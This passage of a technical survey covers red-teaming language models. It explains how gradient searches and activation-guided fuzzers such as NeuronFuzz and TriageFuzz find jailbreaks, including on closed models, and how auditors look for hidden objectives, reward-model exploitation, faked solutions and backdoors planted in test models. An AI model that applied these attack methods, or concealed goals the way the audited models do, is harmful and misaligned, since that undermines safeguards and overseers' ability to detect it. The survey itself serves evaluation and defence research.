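A prompt tuned to one model's activations may not work on another. Winninger and colleagues tried 12 pairings of source and target model, and in half of them no prompt transferred. The highest transfer rate was 33%, to Qwen, which already complied with 12% of the requests without any added text. Prompts tuned to a model's outputs can transfer better, especially if the search uses several models at once. Zou and colleagues ran such a search on several open models, then tried several of the resulting strings with each request to commercial models of the time. At least one string worked for 87% of requests to GPT-3.5, 47% to GPT-4 and 2% to Claude 2. Transfer improved during the first half of the search, then declined as the strings became too specific to the models used to find them.

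### Attribution graphs as guides to search

A tester can choose a target by studying past failures instead of groups of harmful and harmless requests. An attribution graph shows how a model's internal features influence each other on a particular prompt. Each node is a feature, and the weight of an edge from one feature to another is roughly the first feature's activation multiplied by the gradient of the second feature's input with respect to that activation. Multiplying the weights along a path estimates how much the first feature influences the last through that path.

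For example, suppose a cooking assistant has a feature for nuts that influences a feature for allergies, which makes a warning more likely. If the edge weights are 0.8 and 0.5, the path's score is their product, 0.4. Rewording the request lowers the first weight to 0.1 and the score to 0.05, a relative change of about 88%, so the tester might look for other wordings that weaken the same connection.

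*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin et al., 2026) compared attribution graphs for 30 pairs of benign and attack prompts on Llama-2 7B. Four of the attacks succeeded. Path rerouting, the average relative change along the strongest paths, correlated with success at 0.46. Three other measures, including how many features the attack suppressed, did not correlate significantly with success.

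The correlation rests on only four successes, so it is a reason to investigate further and not much more. Two of the replies that Wagle and colleagues counted as successes opened with cautious language, and relabeling either could change the correlation considerably. Among 11 prompts that moved from an innocent topic to a harmful one, path rerouting separated successes from failures perfectly, but the researchers chose both the group and the cutoff after seeing the results. In a larger test, the measure was exactly zero for all 500 pairs because the prompts in each pair were about unrelated topics and their graphs shared no paths.

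An association like this doesn't show that the paths cause the failure. To test that, researchers have to change the suspected component and see whether the behaviour changes. Wagle and colleagues switched off the three features that had increased most in each successful attack, and the model still didn't refuse in any of the four cases. These results don't support the claim in their abstract that targeted interventions improve robustness. The three features made up only about 15% of the increase in activation, so the intervention may have been too small. It also targeted individual features, so it didn't test the effect of the paths.

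*JailbreakLens* (2024) tested seven jailbreak methods on Llama and Vicuna models and reports a different pattern. The jailbreaks suppressed components that produce refusals and strengthened those that produce agreement. The two studies may have examined different layers. Wagle and colleagues' graphs covered only early layers, while Winninger and colleagues found that the components with the most direct effect on refusal were in the last third of the models they tested.

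The best causal evidence comes from Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*. They start with a request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that works. They then copy small parts of the refused request's activations into the jailbreak's run, one SAE direction v at one token at a time, until the model refuses. To choose each patch, they use

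estimated change = (g · v) × ((h_refused − h_jailbreak) · v)

where g is the gradient of the difference between the two runs' predictions for the first token of the reply. This is the token-swap estimate again, applied to one direction inside the model. It is probably more reliable here, because a patch changes only part of one activation vector. Kumar and Ahuja measured its error and found that it was low except in the first layers.

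On Llama-3.1-8B, six to eight patches in early layers were enough to restore refusal on average, while two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 patches. Part of the improvement came from recalculating the estimate after each patch and treating each token separately. Kumar and Ahuja mostly judged refusal by the first token of the reply, which can count a reply as a refusal even if the model goes on to comply.

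In one case, two patches restored refusal by strengthening a feature that responds to harmful requests and weakening one that responds to harmless coding questions. A tester can target these two features in the next search. An explanation from an earlier layer of the same model was less clear, because the patch that finally restored refusal strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that feature.

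Neither study used its findings to guide a new search. A patch that restores refusal shows that the patched component matters for one jailbreak, but a search aimed at that component might find no new failures, or only close copies of the known one.

### What a failed search proves

Gradient search can find a failing input, which is as good as one from a solver once the tester has confirmed the failure by running the model. But if the search finds nothing, a failing input may still exist, whereas a complete solver would have proved that none exists.

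Suppose the tester now wants a higher sentiment score, and the search starts from "not bad", which scores 1. The other options are "not good" (−1), "very bad" (−2) and "very good" (2). Changing either word alone lowers the score, so a search that changes one word at a time and accepts only improvements stops at "not bad" and never reaches "very good".

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) measured how often this kind of miss happens, using tests known to have a solution. For example, GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but an opening bracket earlier in the text can make it produce a closing bracket instead. The researchers used brute force to find short inputs that produced such rare outputs, then checked whether two gradient-guided attacks could find any input that did the same.

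| Method | Tests solved | Tests solved with ten times as many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100% by design because it produced the tests. Even the better attack missed almost nine in ten solutions when it could change only as many tokens as the known solution did.

The same two attacks had made Vicuna produce toxic text in at most 8% of cases. The researchers suspected that the rate was low because the attacks were weak, not because the model was safe, and predicted that a better search might succeed. GCG, which appeared a month later, got Vicuna to comply with 99% of harmful requests. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the tasks were different, but GCG's success showed that the earlier failures didn't mean Vicuna was safe.

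A red team can apply the same check to an internal target by planting failures, or collecting known ones, and measuring how many the search recovers. If it recovers 90% of them, a search that finds nothing is some evidence that similar failures are rare. It is weaker evidence about failures that look different inside the model, since the test cases may all be ones the chosen target happens to detect.

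## Fuzzing loops that score prompts by internal activations

A gradient search mostly works on one prompt, whereas a fuzzer keeps a pool of prompts and must choose which to mutate next. The first fuzzers for language models based that choice entirely on finished replies. Some newer ones use activations, which still provide some information when the model refuses almost everything.

### Fuzzing with only the model's replies

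*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapted AFL's loop to jailbreaks. The seeds are templates that people wrote to surround a request. GPTFuzzer has a language model rewrite a template, inserts a request and sends the result to the target model. A small classifier acts as the test oracle. If it judges that the reply complies, GPTFuzzer adds the new template to the pool. Otherwise, GPTFuzzer discards it.

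The loop works well when it starts from templates that have already succeeded. Yu and colleagues tested it on 46 requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat had refused with every human-written template, and allowed up to 500 replies per request. When GPTFuzzer started from the five templates that had worked best on other requests, it succeeded on all 46 and needed about 22 replies for each. When it started only from templates that had never worked on this model, it succeeded on 21 and used 359 replies on average.

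Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe a later version of the tool in *LLM-Fuzzer* and note that it has neither code coverage nor crashes to guide it. The reward for a reply is 1 if the classifier labels it harmful and 0 if not. When LLM-Fuzzer tries a template on many requests, the reward is the share that succeed, so 18 successes in 20 give 0.9. This distinguishes good templates from better ones, but a template that fails all 20 times gets 0 however close it came to succeeding.

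Zeros are very common with a model that nearly always refuses. *NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 4,000 jailbreak prompts, and the model complied with only 14 (0.35%). At that rate, a fuzzer would need 286 replies on average to get its first success, and it could not rank the failures before it.

Judging errors make the problem worse. In validation, GPTFuzzer's classifier wrongly counted 2.7% of failed attempts as successes. At the same error rate, 10,000 replies from GPT-OSS-20B would include about 35 real successes and 270 false ones, so most templates in the pool would be there by mistake.

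Black-box fuzzers have improved a lot despite these problems. With 4,000 queries for 200 requests, *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025) reports success on 98% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 28% for GPTFuzzer. So beating GPTFuzzer or LLM-Fuzzer isn't enough to show that a fuzzer needs activations.

### NeuronFuzz's alarm score

Xu and colleagues' fuzzer, NeuronFuzz, scores each prompt during prefill instead of judging the finished reply. The score comes from a classifier that uses the activations of selected feed-forward neurons to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Xu and colleagues call this classifier the SafetyOracle, but it doesn't decide whether the model has failed, as a test oracle would.

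They took two precautions to stop the classifier from learning irrelevant patterns. Some training examples put a harmful request and a harmless one inside the same jailbreak template, so the template's style doesn't help tell them apart. They also fitted classifiers to many random samples of the data and kept only the neurons that were regularly useful and nearly always counted towards a "harmful" classification.

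If z is the vector of selected activations, rescaled to a common range, the alarm score is

S = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·z + b)))

where w and b are learned. A score near 1 means that the activations look like those of a harmful request.

Suppose a cooking assistant has instructions not to reveal a secret ingredient, and a classifier for it uses two neurons, with w = (1, 1) and b = 0. One prompt gives z = (2, 1) and a score of 0.95, and another gives z = (0.5, 0) and a score of 0.62. The assistant refuses both, so a fuzzer that uses only replies gives both prompts a reward of 0. NeuronFuzz would mutate the second prompt because it has the lower score.

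NeuronFuzz changes the words in the template where the score's gradient is largest, using a small language model to suggest replacements that fit the context. It leaves the request unchanged, so the search can't lower the score by altering the request instead of causing a real failure. It generates a reply only at the end of the search, to check whether the final prompt works.

### Distance to a goal instead of coverage

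Xu and colleagues say that coverage-guided fuzzing inspired their design, but NeuronFuzz is closer to directed fuzzing. *BullsEye* (2026) explains that a coverage-guided fuzzer tries to explore as much of a program as possible, while a directed fuzzer tries to minimise the distance between an input's execution and a chosen target. NeuronFuzz rewards a prompt for lowering the alarm score rather than for reaching a new internal state, so a prompt can earn a reward even if every neuron involved has been active many times before.

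*Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Pham and colleagues, 2017) introduced this approach with AFLGo, a modified version of AFL. Before fuzzing starts, AFLGo calculates how far each block of code is from the target. An input's distance is the average distance of the blocks it runs. For example, an input that runs blocks 4, 3 and 2 steps from the target has a distance of 3. An input that also runs a block one step away has a distance of 2.5, so AFLGo eventually mutates it more often.

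Directed fuzzing can save a lot of time when the tester knows where to aim. Böhme and colleagues aimed AFLGo, a directed fuzzer, at the code change that had introduced Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library. AFLGo exposed the flaw in 19 minutes on average, while a directed tool based on constraint solving did not expose it in 24 hours. AFLGo also reached its targets 3 to 11 times as fast as ordinary AFL in one library and 1.5 to 2 times as fast in a set of programming tools.

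A directed search can also get stuck when the input closest to the target is on a route that no input can complete, even though a longer route would work. AFLGo therefore begins by seeking coverage, as AFL does, and gradually shifts its effort to the inputs closest to the target. *The Progress, Challenges, and Perspectives of Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (2020) calls these phases exploration and exploitation.

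For NeuronFuzz, a dead end would be a prompt that has a low alarm score but that the model still refuses. Winninger and colleagues saw this problem in their gradient searches. NeuronFuzz has no separate coverage phase. It uses LLM-Fuzzer's scheduler, which gives some turns to less-tried templates, whether or not they reach new internal states.

AFLGo gets its distances from the structure of the program, whereas NeuronFuzz's score is a learned association between activations and harmful requests. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether a lower score brings the model closer to failing.

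### Does the score track failures?

Xu and colleagues combined 4,000 harmful requests with jailbreak templates that they hadn't used to train the classifier, then generated replies from five open models. On every model, the successful prompts had lower average scores than the failed ones. On DeepSeek-R1-14B, for example, successful prompts averaged 0.56 and failed ones averaged 0.94.

For three models with enough successes, they also sorted the prompts by score, divided them into ten equal groups and compared each group's score with its failure rate. The rank correlations were −0.927 for DeepSeek-R1-14B, −0.964 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and −0.976 for Gemma-3-4B. With ten groups, −0.976 means the order was perfect except for two swaps between neighbouring groups. Each group contains 400 prompts, so the correlations don't show how well the score ranks individual prompts.

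They are also probably somewhat optimistic, because Xu and colleagues compared five kinds of classifier on this same measure and chose the best. The strength of the correlation averaged 0.956 for the best classifier, 0.893 for a small neural network and between 0.575 and 0.642 for the other three. Surprisingly, the best and worst were both logistic regressions on the same neurons and differed mainly in how they penalised large weights.

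This analysis leaves out the two models that refused most often, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-E4B. Guidance matters most on models like these, so the discovery rates are better evidence than this analysis of how useful the score is.

### Discovery rates

Xu and colleagues ran NeuronFuzz on 100 harmful requests that they had not used to build the classifier. The discovery rate is the share of requests for which a method found at least one working jailbreak. Two safety classifiers judged each reply, and people settled disagreements. The table includes the two strongest black-box baselines, LLM-Fuzzer and PAIR. In PAIR, a language model revises a prompt after reading the target's replies.

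| Model | Starting templates | PAIR | LLM-Fuzzer | NeuronFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 18% | 94% | 93% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25% | 81% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4% | 37% | 49% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 43% | 48% | 96% |

On the first three models, the best baseline was already close to 100%, so NeuronFuzz had little room to do better. On the two that refused most, it beat the best baseline by 27 and 48 percentage points. These results are consistent with the score helping mainly when successful replies are rare. NeuronFuzz also took about a minute and generated one reply per discovery, compared with 180 to 304 replies for LLM-Fuzzer.

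The replies may have been less useful to an attacker than these rates suggest. In a related test of templates designed to work on many requests, another language model graded the replies from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (convincing and specific), and GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.445. The grader's ratings for convincingness and specificity alone would give about 0.78. If those ratings leave out refusals, the grader counted roughly two-fifths of the replies as refusals. It's unclear how many of these the other judges also counted as failures.

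### What the ablations separate

Xu and colleagues removed parts of NeuronFuzz one at a time to find out which were responsible for its results. They ran this ablation on GPT-OSS-20B with a larger search budget than in the main test.

| Feedback | Choice of words to change | Discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure of the reply | Random | 4% |
| Alarm score | Random | 21% |
| Alarm score | Gradient | 99% |

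The continuous score added 17 points when the fuzzer used it only to rank prompts. Using the score's gradient to choose which words to change added another 78. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing the mutations this way, which requires gradients as well as activations.

The 4% result understates how well feedback from replies can work. LLM-Fuzzer's only feedback is also whether replies succeed, yet it reached 48% on the same model. The two methods had different budgets and used different mutations. LLM-Fuzzer has a language model rewrite whole templates, while the weakened version of NeuronFuzz replaces a few words at random. Combining LLM-Fuzzer's rewriting with the alarm score would better show what the score adds to a strong black-box fuzzer.

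Another useful comparison would be with a continuous score from the model's output. *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026) describes a fuzzer for models that detect a writer's stance on an issue. The fuzzer uses the model's confidence in its answer as feedback, without reading activations. A fuzzer for chat models could similarly use the probability that a reply will begin with a refusal, which is available at the end of prefill.

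Xu and colleagues also tested GCG and AutoDAN, which use a related score, the probability of an agreeable opening. On GPT-OSS-20B, GCG reached only 0% and AutoDAN only 19%. Xu and colleagues argue that this score has become less reliable because recent models can begin agreeably without then giving harmful content. But GCG and AutoDAN also search differently from NeuronFuzz, so the results don't isolate the effect of the score.

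The choice of neurons matters. In a separate ablation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the discovery rate fell from 100% to 16% when the neurons were chosen at random. At least one starting template already worked for 25% of requests, so trying all the original templates and reading the replies would have succeeded on more requests than fuzzing with the random-neuron score.

Good classification wasn't enough either. When Xu and colleagues chose neurons with a simpler statistical rule, the classifier still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly (the area under the ROC curve was 0.974 instead of 0.989), but the discovery rate fell to 82%. A team building its own score should therefore check it against the model's replies before using it to guide a search.

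### Guidance from a different model

NeuronFuzz needs the weights of the model it searches. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the internals of an open surrogate model to guide tests of a closed one. Its fuzzer, TriageFuzz, uses an attention head in the surrogate to estimate which words in a prompt contribute most to a refusal. A language model rewrites those parts, and the closed model replies to the new prompts. If none of them works, a probe on the surrogate's activations scores them, and TriageFuzz gives more mutations to those that seem least likely to be refused.

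The method assumes that different models tend to refuse the same prompts. To check this, Chen and colleagues trained a probe in each of several open models and compared how the probes ranked a mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The rank correlations between models were often close to 0.90.

This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. If half the prompts are harmful, two probes that rank every harmful prompt above every harmless one will have a correlation of 0.75, even if they order the prompts within each group at random. A correlation of 0.90 would then correspond to about 0.6 within the groups. The probes' rankings seem to agree on more than which prompts are harmful, but they agree only moderately within the groups, and a fuzzer has to rank harmful prompts against each other.

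TriageFuzz still did well on closed models. The table compares its success rates after 10 and 25 queries per request with those of PAIR, the strongest of three black-box baselines.

| Closed model | PAIR, 10 queries | TriageFuzz, 10 queries | PAIR, 25 queries | TriageFuzz, 25 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49.5% | 68% | 74% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 50% | 61.5% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.5% | 47.5% | 28% | 80.5% |

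As with NeuronFuzz, the advantage was largest on the model that resisted the baselines most. Changing the surrogate usually changed the success rate on open targets by only two to four points, but all three surrogates had about 7 or 8 billion parameters. When Chen and colleagues chose the words to rewrite at random, the attack took longer to succeed, so the surrogate's estimates helped. An automatic judge decided whether each attack succeeded, and the closed models are all old by late-2026 standards.

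Xu and colleagues tested a more demanding kind of transfer. They optimised templates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B together, then used them unchanged on other models. The best template worked on an average of 70% of requests to eight open models and 44% of requests to six models accessed through an API. Among the API models, the rate ranged from 17% on Grok-4.5 to 85% on Gemini-2.5-Pro. The baseline rate was at most 8%, but apparently for requests without any template. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the search improved on the original templates.

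Adding a third source model made transfer much worse. On Qwen3.6-35B, for example, success fell from 68% to 29%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models' gradients pointed to conflicting changes.

These results suggest that outsiders, not only developers, can get some of the benefit of internal guidance by using an open model as a surrogate. They also mean that a prompt that makes an open model fail is worth trying on closed ones. But a search guided by a surrogate favours weaknesses that the surrogate shares with the closed model. To find a weakness that exists only in the closed model, a tester would need that model's own activations or a search that doesn't depend on the surrogate.

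### Using the score as a detector

Developers can also use the alarm score for defence. Xu and colleagues noticed that harmless requests usually score near 0 and undisguised harmful requests near 1, while successful jailbreaks often fall in between. They therefore calculate

D = 1 − |2S − 1|

which is highest when S is 0.5. A prompt with an alarm score of 0.02 or 0.98 gets a D of 0.04, while one with an alarm score of 0.6 gets 0.8.

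The detector found 88% of successful jailbreaks, averaged over three models, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of other prompts. But if one prompt in 1,000 were a successful jailbreak, more than 98% of the flagged prompts would be false alarms. The detector would therefore be more useful for choosing which prompts to check more closely than for blocking prompts outright.

The test used ordinary jailbreak templates, not ones that NeuronFuzz had optimised to make the alarm score as low as possible. If NeuronFuzz reduced a prompt's score to 0.05, D would be only 0.1 and the prompt would look harmless. A developer who plans to use both tools should test the detector on the fuzzer's output.

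### Failures that the score can miss

NeuronFuzz can only search for failures related to its alarm score, which comes from known harmful requests. If a model gives a wrong cooking time or flatters a user, the request may look harmless throughout, so the score has nothing to measure. RACC's safety concepts have the same limit.

Some jailbreaks may also work without lowering the alarm score much. Successful prompts had average scores between 0.49 and 0.63 across the five models, so at least some of them scored fairly high. The model may have internally represented those requests as harmful and still complied. A search that always selects lower scores will tend to miss such failures.

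The search may settle on one kind of failure among those it can find. Yu and colleagues warned that a standard scheduler could keep selecting descendants of an early success, so they designed GPTFuzzer's scheduler, which NeuronFuzz also uses, to spread its choices more widely. They still acknowledged that GPTFuzzer's templates often resembled the human-written ones, which made new attack patterns hard to find. NeuronFuzz may be even more limited because it only replaces individual words in the template.

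The discovery rate doesn't reveal this problem. If one trick works on all 100 requests, the rate is 100%, even though the red team has found only one weakness. In Xu and colleagues' test of shared templates, five templates covered at least 90% of requests on four models and 82% on the fifth, so a few weaknesses may account for most of the discoveries. A red team could group its successes by the kind of template and by the internal changes they cause, then steer later searches away from the largest groups. A coverage phase like AFLGo's could also keep some unusual prompts in the pool before the search narrows.

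Another limit is that Xu and colleagues ran the white-box search only on models with at most 21 billion parameters. The templates worked on some much larger models, but that doesn't show how well the score would guide a search on one. A developer of a large model could test this by building a score from the model's activations and running the same ablations.

Independent replications would be especially valuable because each ablation that measured discovery rates used only one model, and small changes in the classifier had large effects. A replication could start with GPT-OSS-20B, which had the largest reported gain and is available to anyone. It could compare NeuronFuzz with a newer black-box fuzzer and with a fuzzer that uses a score based on the model's output.

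## Do internals help auditors find hidden behaviour?

NeuronFuzz and the gradient searches start from a known kind of failure, but auditors often start with less information. A developer may suspect that training has given a model an unwanted goal or habit, but not know what it is or when it appears. The auditor then has no test oracle to judge the replies and no target for a directed search.

Software coverage is meant to help find bugs that nobody suspects, by leading a fuzzer into untested code. A model's internals might similarly help auditors find behaviours they don't suspect, even if SAE features are imperfect units of coverage. To test this, researchers train a model to have a particular behaviour and hide it, then ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

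### A blind auditing game

Four teams played such a game in Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The organisers invented 52 flaws in reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's replies during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate, even for an omelette. The organisers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 flaws and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned a general goal of doing whatever it believed reward models liked. The organisers then trained it to hide this goal.

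The four teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. After an open-ended investigation, each team was told one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed was the only one without the training data. The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the few documents that described the flaws.

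The best team found those documents after one researcher worked with an SAE for 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and searched the active features until finding one that responded to text about reward-model flaws. The training texts that activated this feature most strongly were the documents the team needed.

Anthropic later found that an ordinary search for training documents similar in meaning to that sentence worked equally well. The sentence and the documents both discussed AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so the auditor could connect them without reading the model's internals.

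The SAE was more useful when the auditor started from a symptom. A search for texts similar to the chocolate omelette recipe returned only more recipes. But as the model wrote the recipe, features about reward-model flaws were active alongside those about cooking. The researchers switched the reward-model features on and off and showed that these features caused the model to add the chocolate.

This is good evidence that internals can explain a strange behaviour once someone has noticed it. The game is much weaker evidence of how often they help auditors succeed, because there were only four teams and the losing team also lacked the training data. Black-box tricks also produced clues about the game's model, which is the same one used in Marks's noise experiment. One trick was to write the first few words of the model's reply and let it continue. Researchers call this prefilling, but "forced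 opening" is a clearer name because the trick is unrelated to the prefill pass. Another was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep secrets had less effect.

### Guessing a secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) compared such tricks with internal methods on three kinds of model. The first gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. The second followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, but wouldn't reveal it. The third gave advice that assumed the user was a woman (or, in another version, a man) while denying that it knew the user's gender.

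The auditor was a smaller language model. It was told what kind of secret to look for, so its task was easier than in the blind game. It received one exchange with the audited model and an elicitation method's output, then made one guess, or five for the encoded instruction.

One of the internal methods was the logit lens. A language model normally turns its final activation vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same calculation to a vector from an earlier layer, which may reveal a word that the model is using internally but does not output. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and random noise.

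When the auditor asked directly for the secret, black-box methods worked best in all three settings. Forced openings and sampling the user's side both succeeded more than 90% of the time on the instruction and the gender, although a random guess at the gender would be right half the time. No method worked well on the secret word. The logit lens and SAEs helped on the instruction and the gender, but less than the black-box methods. Noise was largely ineffective.

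An earlier draft reported that internal methods performed best on the secret word. For that draft, the researchers had trained the word and gender models on small datasets with no unrelated conversations. They later concluded that this training had biased the activations towards the secret and made it unrealistically easy to read. For the revised version, they added at least ten times as many unrelated examples, and the internal methods lost their advantage.

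The choice of question also matters. During ordinary conversations, the logit lens and SAEs improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. But Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. Auditors who use internals therefore still need to find prompts that make the model use what it is hiding.

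### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, the largest comparison of auditing tools, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic or faking solutions to programming problems that have none, appear only in particular situations.

The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on transcripts of an assistant showing it and others on 40,000 fictional documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method had the model imitate replies that reveal nothing, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. These combinations gave four models per behaviour and 56 in total.

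The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target in each configuration.

| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
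|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User's side of the conversation with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Forced openings with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without varied prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Four other internal tools, on average | about 38–39% |

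In text completion, the model continues raw text with no chat format. The three best tools used an auxiliary language model to write up to 100 different prompts at a time, guided by the agent's hint if there was one. Without the auxiliary model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Most of the improvement therefore came from running many varied prompts, which doesn't require access to internals.

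The four other internal tools were an SAE, the logit lens, another kind of steering and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe activations in words. The table's figure for them is calculated from the averages Sheshadri and colleagues give for each type of target. All five internal tools together averaged almost exactly the same as chat alone, but steering towards honesty lowered that average considerably. The other four averaged about three points better than chat, and activation oracles and the second kind of steering did best.

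Tools that use model internals helped mainly on the easiest targets. On models trained on documents with the milder secrecy training, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On transcript-trained models with the same secrecy training, the tools changed the rate by about one percentage point. After the stronger secrecy training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on transcript-trained ones.

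Much of the black-box tools' success also came from the document-trained models. On these models, text completion with varied prompts succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the milder secrecy training and 82.6% with the stronger. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on transcript-trained models. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may write more such documents when an auditor gives it raw text to continue. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even before any secrecy training, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for transcript-trained models.

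The hardest group was the transcript-trained models with the stronger secrecy training. The average success rate across tools on these models was 22.2%. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Results were more encouraging for some individual models. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user asked about specific legislation. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight when it also had SAE features about AI governance and regulation to suggest a topic. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two varied-prompt tools. For the model that praised Anthropic researchers, no internal tool helped, but sampling the user's side of the conversation worked in 15 of 16 runs. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which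 showed the agent what kind of user to imitate.

### Why useful evidence can go unused

Sheshadri and colleagues also gave each tool's output to a language model without running a full investigation. Some tools that looked informative in these tests didn't make the agent more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the problem was that the agent underused its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When it could force the model's opening words, it often chose ones the model would probably have written anyway. The auxiliary model avoided this by generating a large batch of varied prompts on each call.

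A tool could also distract the agent from something the agent would have found without it. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Petri's summaries helped the agent identify a model that gave in to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17). But they made the agent worse at identifying a model that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60), because it relied on the summaries and explored less.

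In other runs, the agent saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For the model that faked programming solutions, the SAE returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and never checked how the model handled an impossible test. It made a similar mistake with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries plainly described a model becoming more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent concluded that the model was sycophantic.

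A fuzzer saves any input that reaches new code without interpreting it, but an auditor has to turn a list of features into a hypothesis and then into a test. Even an accurate feature is therefore less useful to an auditor than a new branch is to a fuzzer.

### Comparing a model with its base

If the auditor also has the model from before fine-tuning, the search can focus on what changed, which researchers call model diffing. KLEE similarly compared two versions of a Unix utility, but with neural networks the comparison can include weights and activations as well as outputs.

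The simplest signal is the difference in logits. One method in *Diff Mining* (2026) exaggerates this difference as the model writes. If s_new and s_old are a token's logits in the fine-tuned model and its base, the usual calculation is

amplified logit = s_new + α(s_new − s_old)

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a cooking assistant to promote plum jam. For the next word in a recipe, the base model gives butter, honey and plum jam logits of 2, 1 and −1. Fine-tuning raises plum jam's logit to 0, which raises its probability from 3.5% to 9%. Amplification with α = 2 raises the logit to 2, the same as butter's, and the probability to 42%. An auditor who reads a few amplified recipes is therefore much more likely to notice the plum jam.

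A white-box method can compare the weights directly. If ΔW is the change in a weight matrix, singular value decomposition splits it into simple pieces, ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that keeps only the first piece, on the theory that it contains most of the planted behaviour. On AuditBench, this method did much better than earlier ones on document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on transcript-trained models. A black-box method that amplifies logit differences did equally well. It can also work without the base model, by using a model with a safety prompt as the comparison.

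The weight method may have succeeded partly because of how Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench. They planted each behaviour with a low-rank adapter, a form of fine-tuning that limits the change in each matrix to a small number of pieces, here 64. Training that updates all the weights has no such limit, so its effects could be more spread out.

Activations may also provide evidence, but differences in them can be hard to attribute to fine-tuning. A feature may be more active because the model has changed or because its input text has. Barez and colleagues describe a way to separate these causes. The method starts with an SAE for the base model and trains it further in stages, introducing the new model and the new data separately before combining them, so researchers can see which change altered a feature.

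Another approach trains one dictionary of features on two models together and looks for features that only one model has. It works even when the models have different architectures. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents it as a first step towards finding "unknown unknowns", which auditors must then confirm by other methods.

As with uncertainty scores for image classifiers, a simple baseline is hard to beat. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared an SAE-based method with a language model that looks for differences between two models' replies. Both methods found that a fine-tuned Qwen model gave harmful advice, and found undocumented differences between preview and stable releases of Gemini. Neither found that a Gemma model assumed its users were women. The assumption rarely affected the model's replies to the test's 1,000 prompts,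 so both reported side effects of the fine-tuning instead.

That failure is a coverage problem. Having the base model narrows what to look for, but the auditor still needs prompts on which the two models differ in the relevant way. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* reached a similar conclusion from games in which auditors had to pick the compromised model from a pair. With hints about the behaviour, adversarial attacks identified the compromised image classifier every time. Effective audits of language models also depended on hints.

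Backdoors are especially hard to find because the hidden behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Methods that examine the weights can look for a backdoor without knowing the trigger, but an attacker may know about those methods. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) therefore compares diffing methods on backdoors, including some designed to evade them.

### Audits before release

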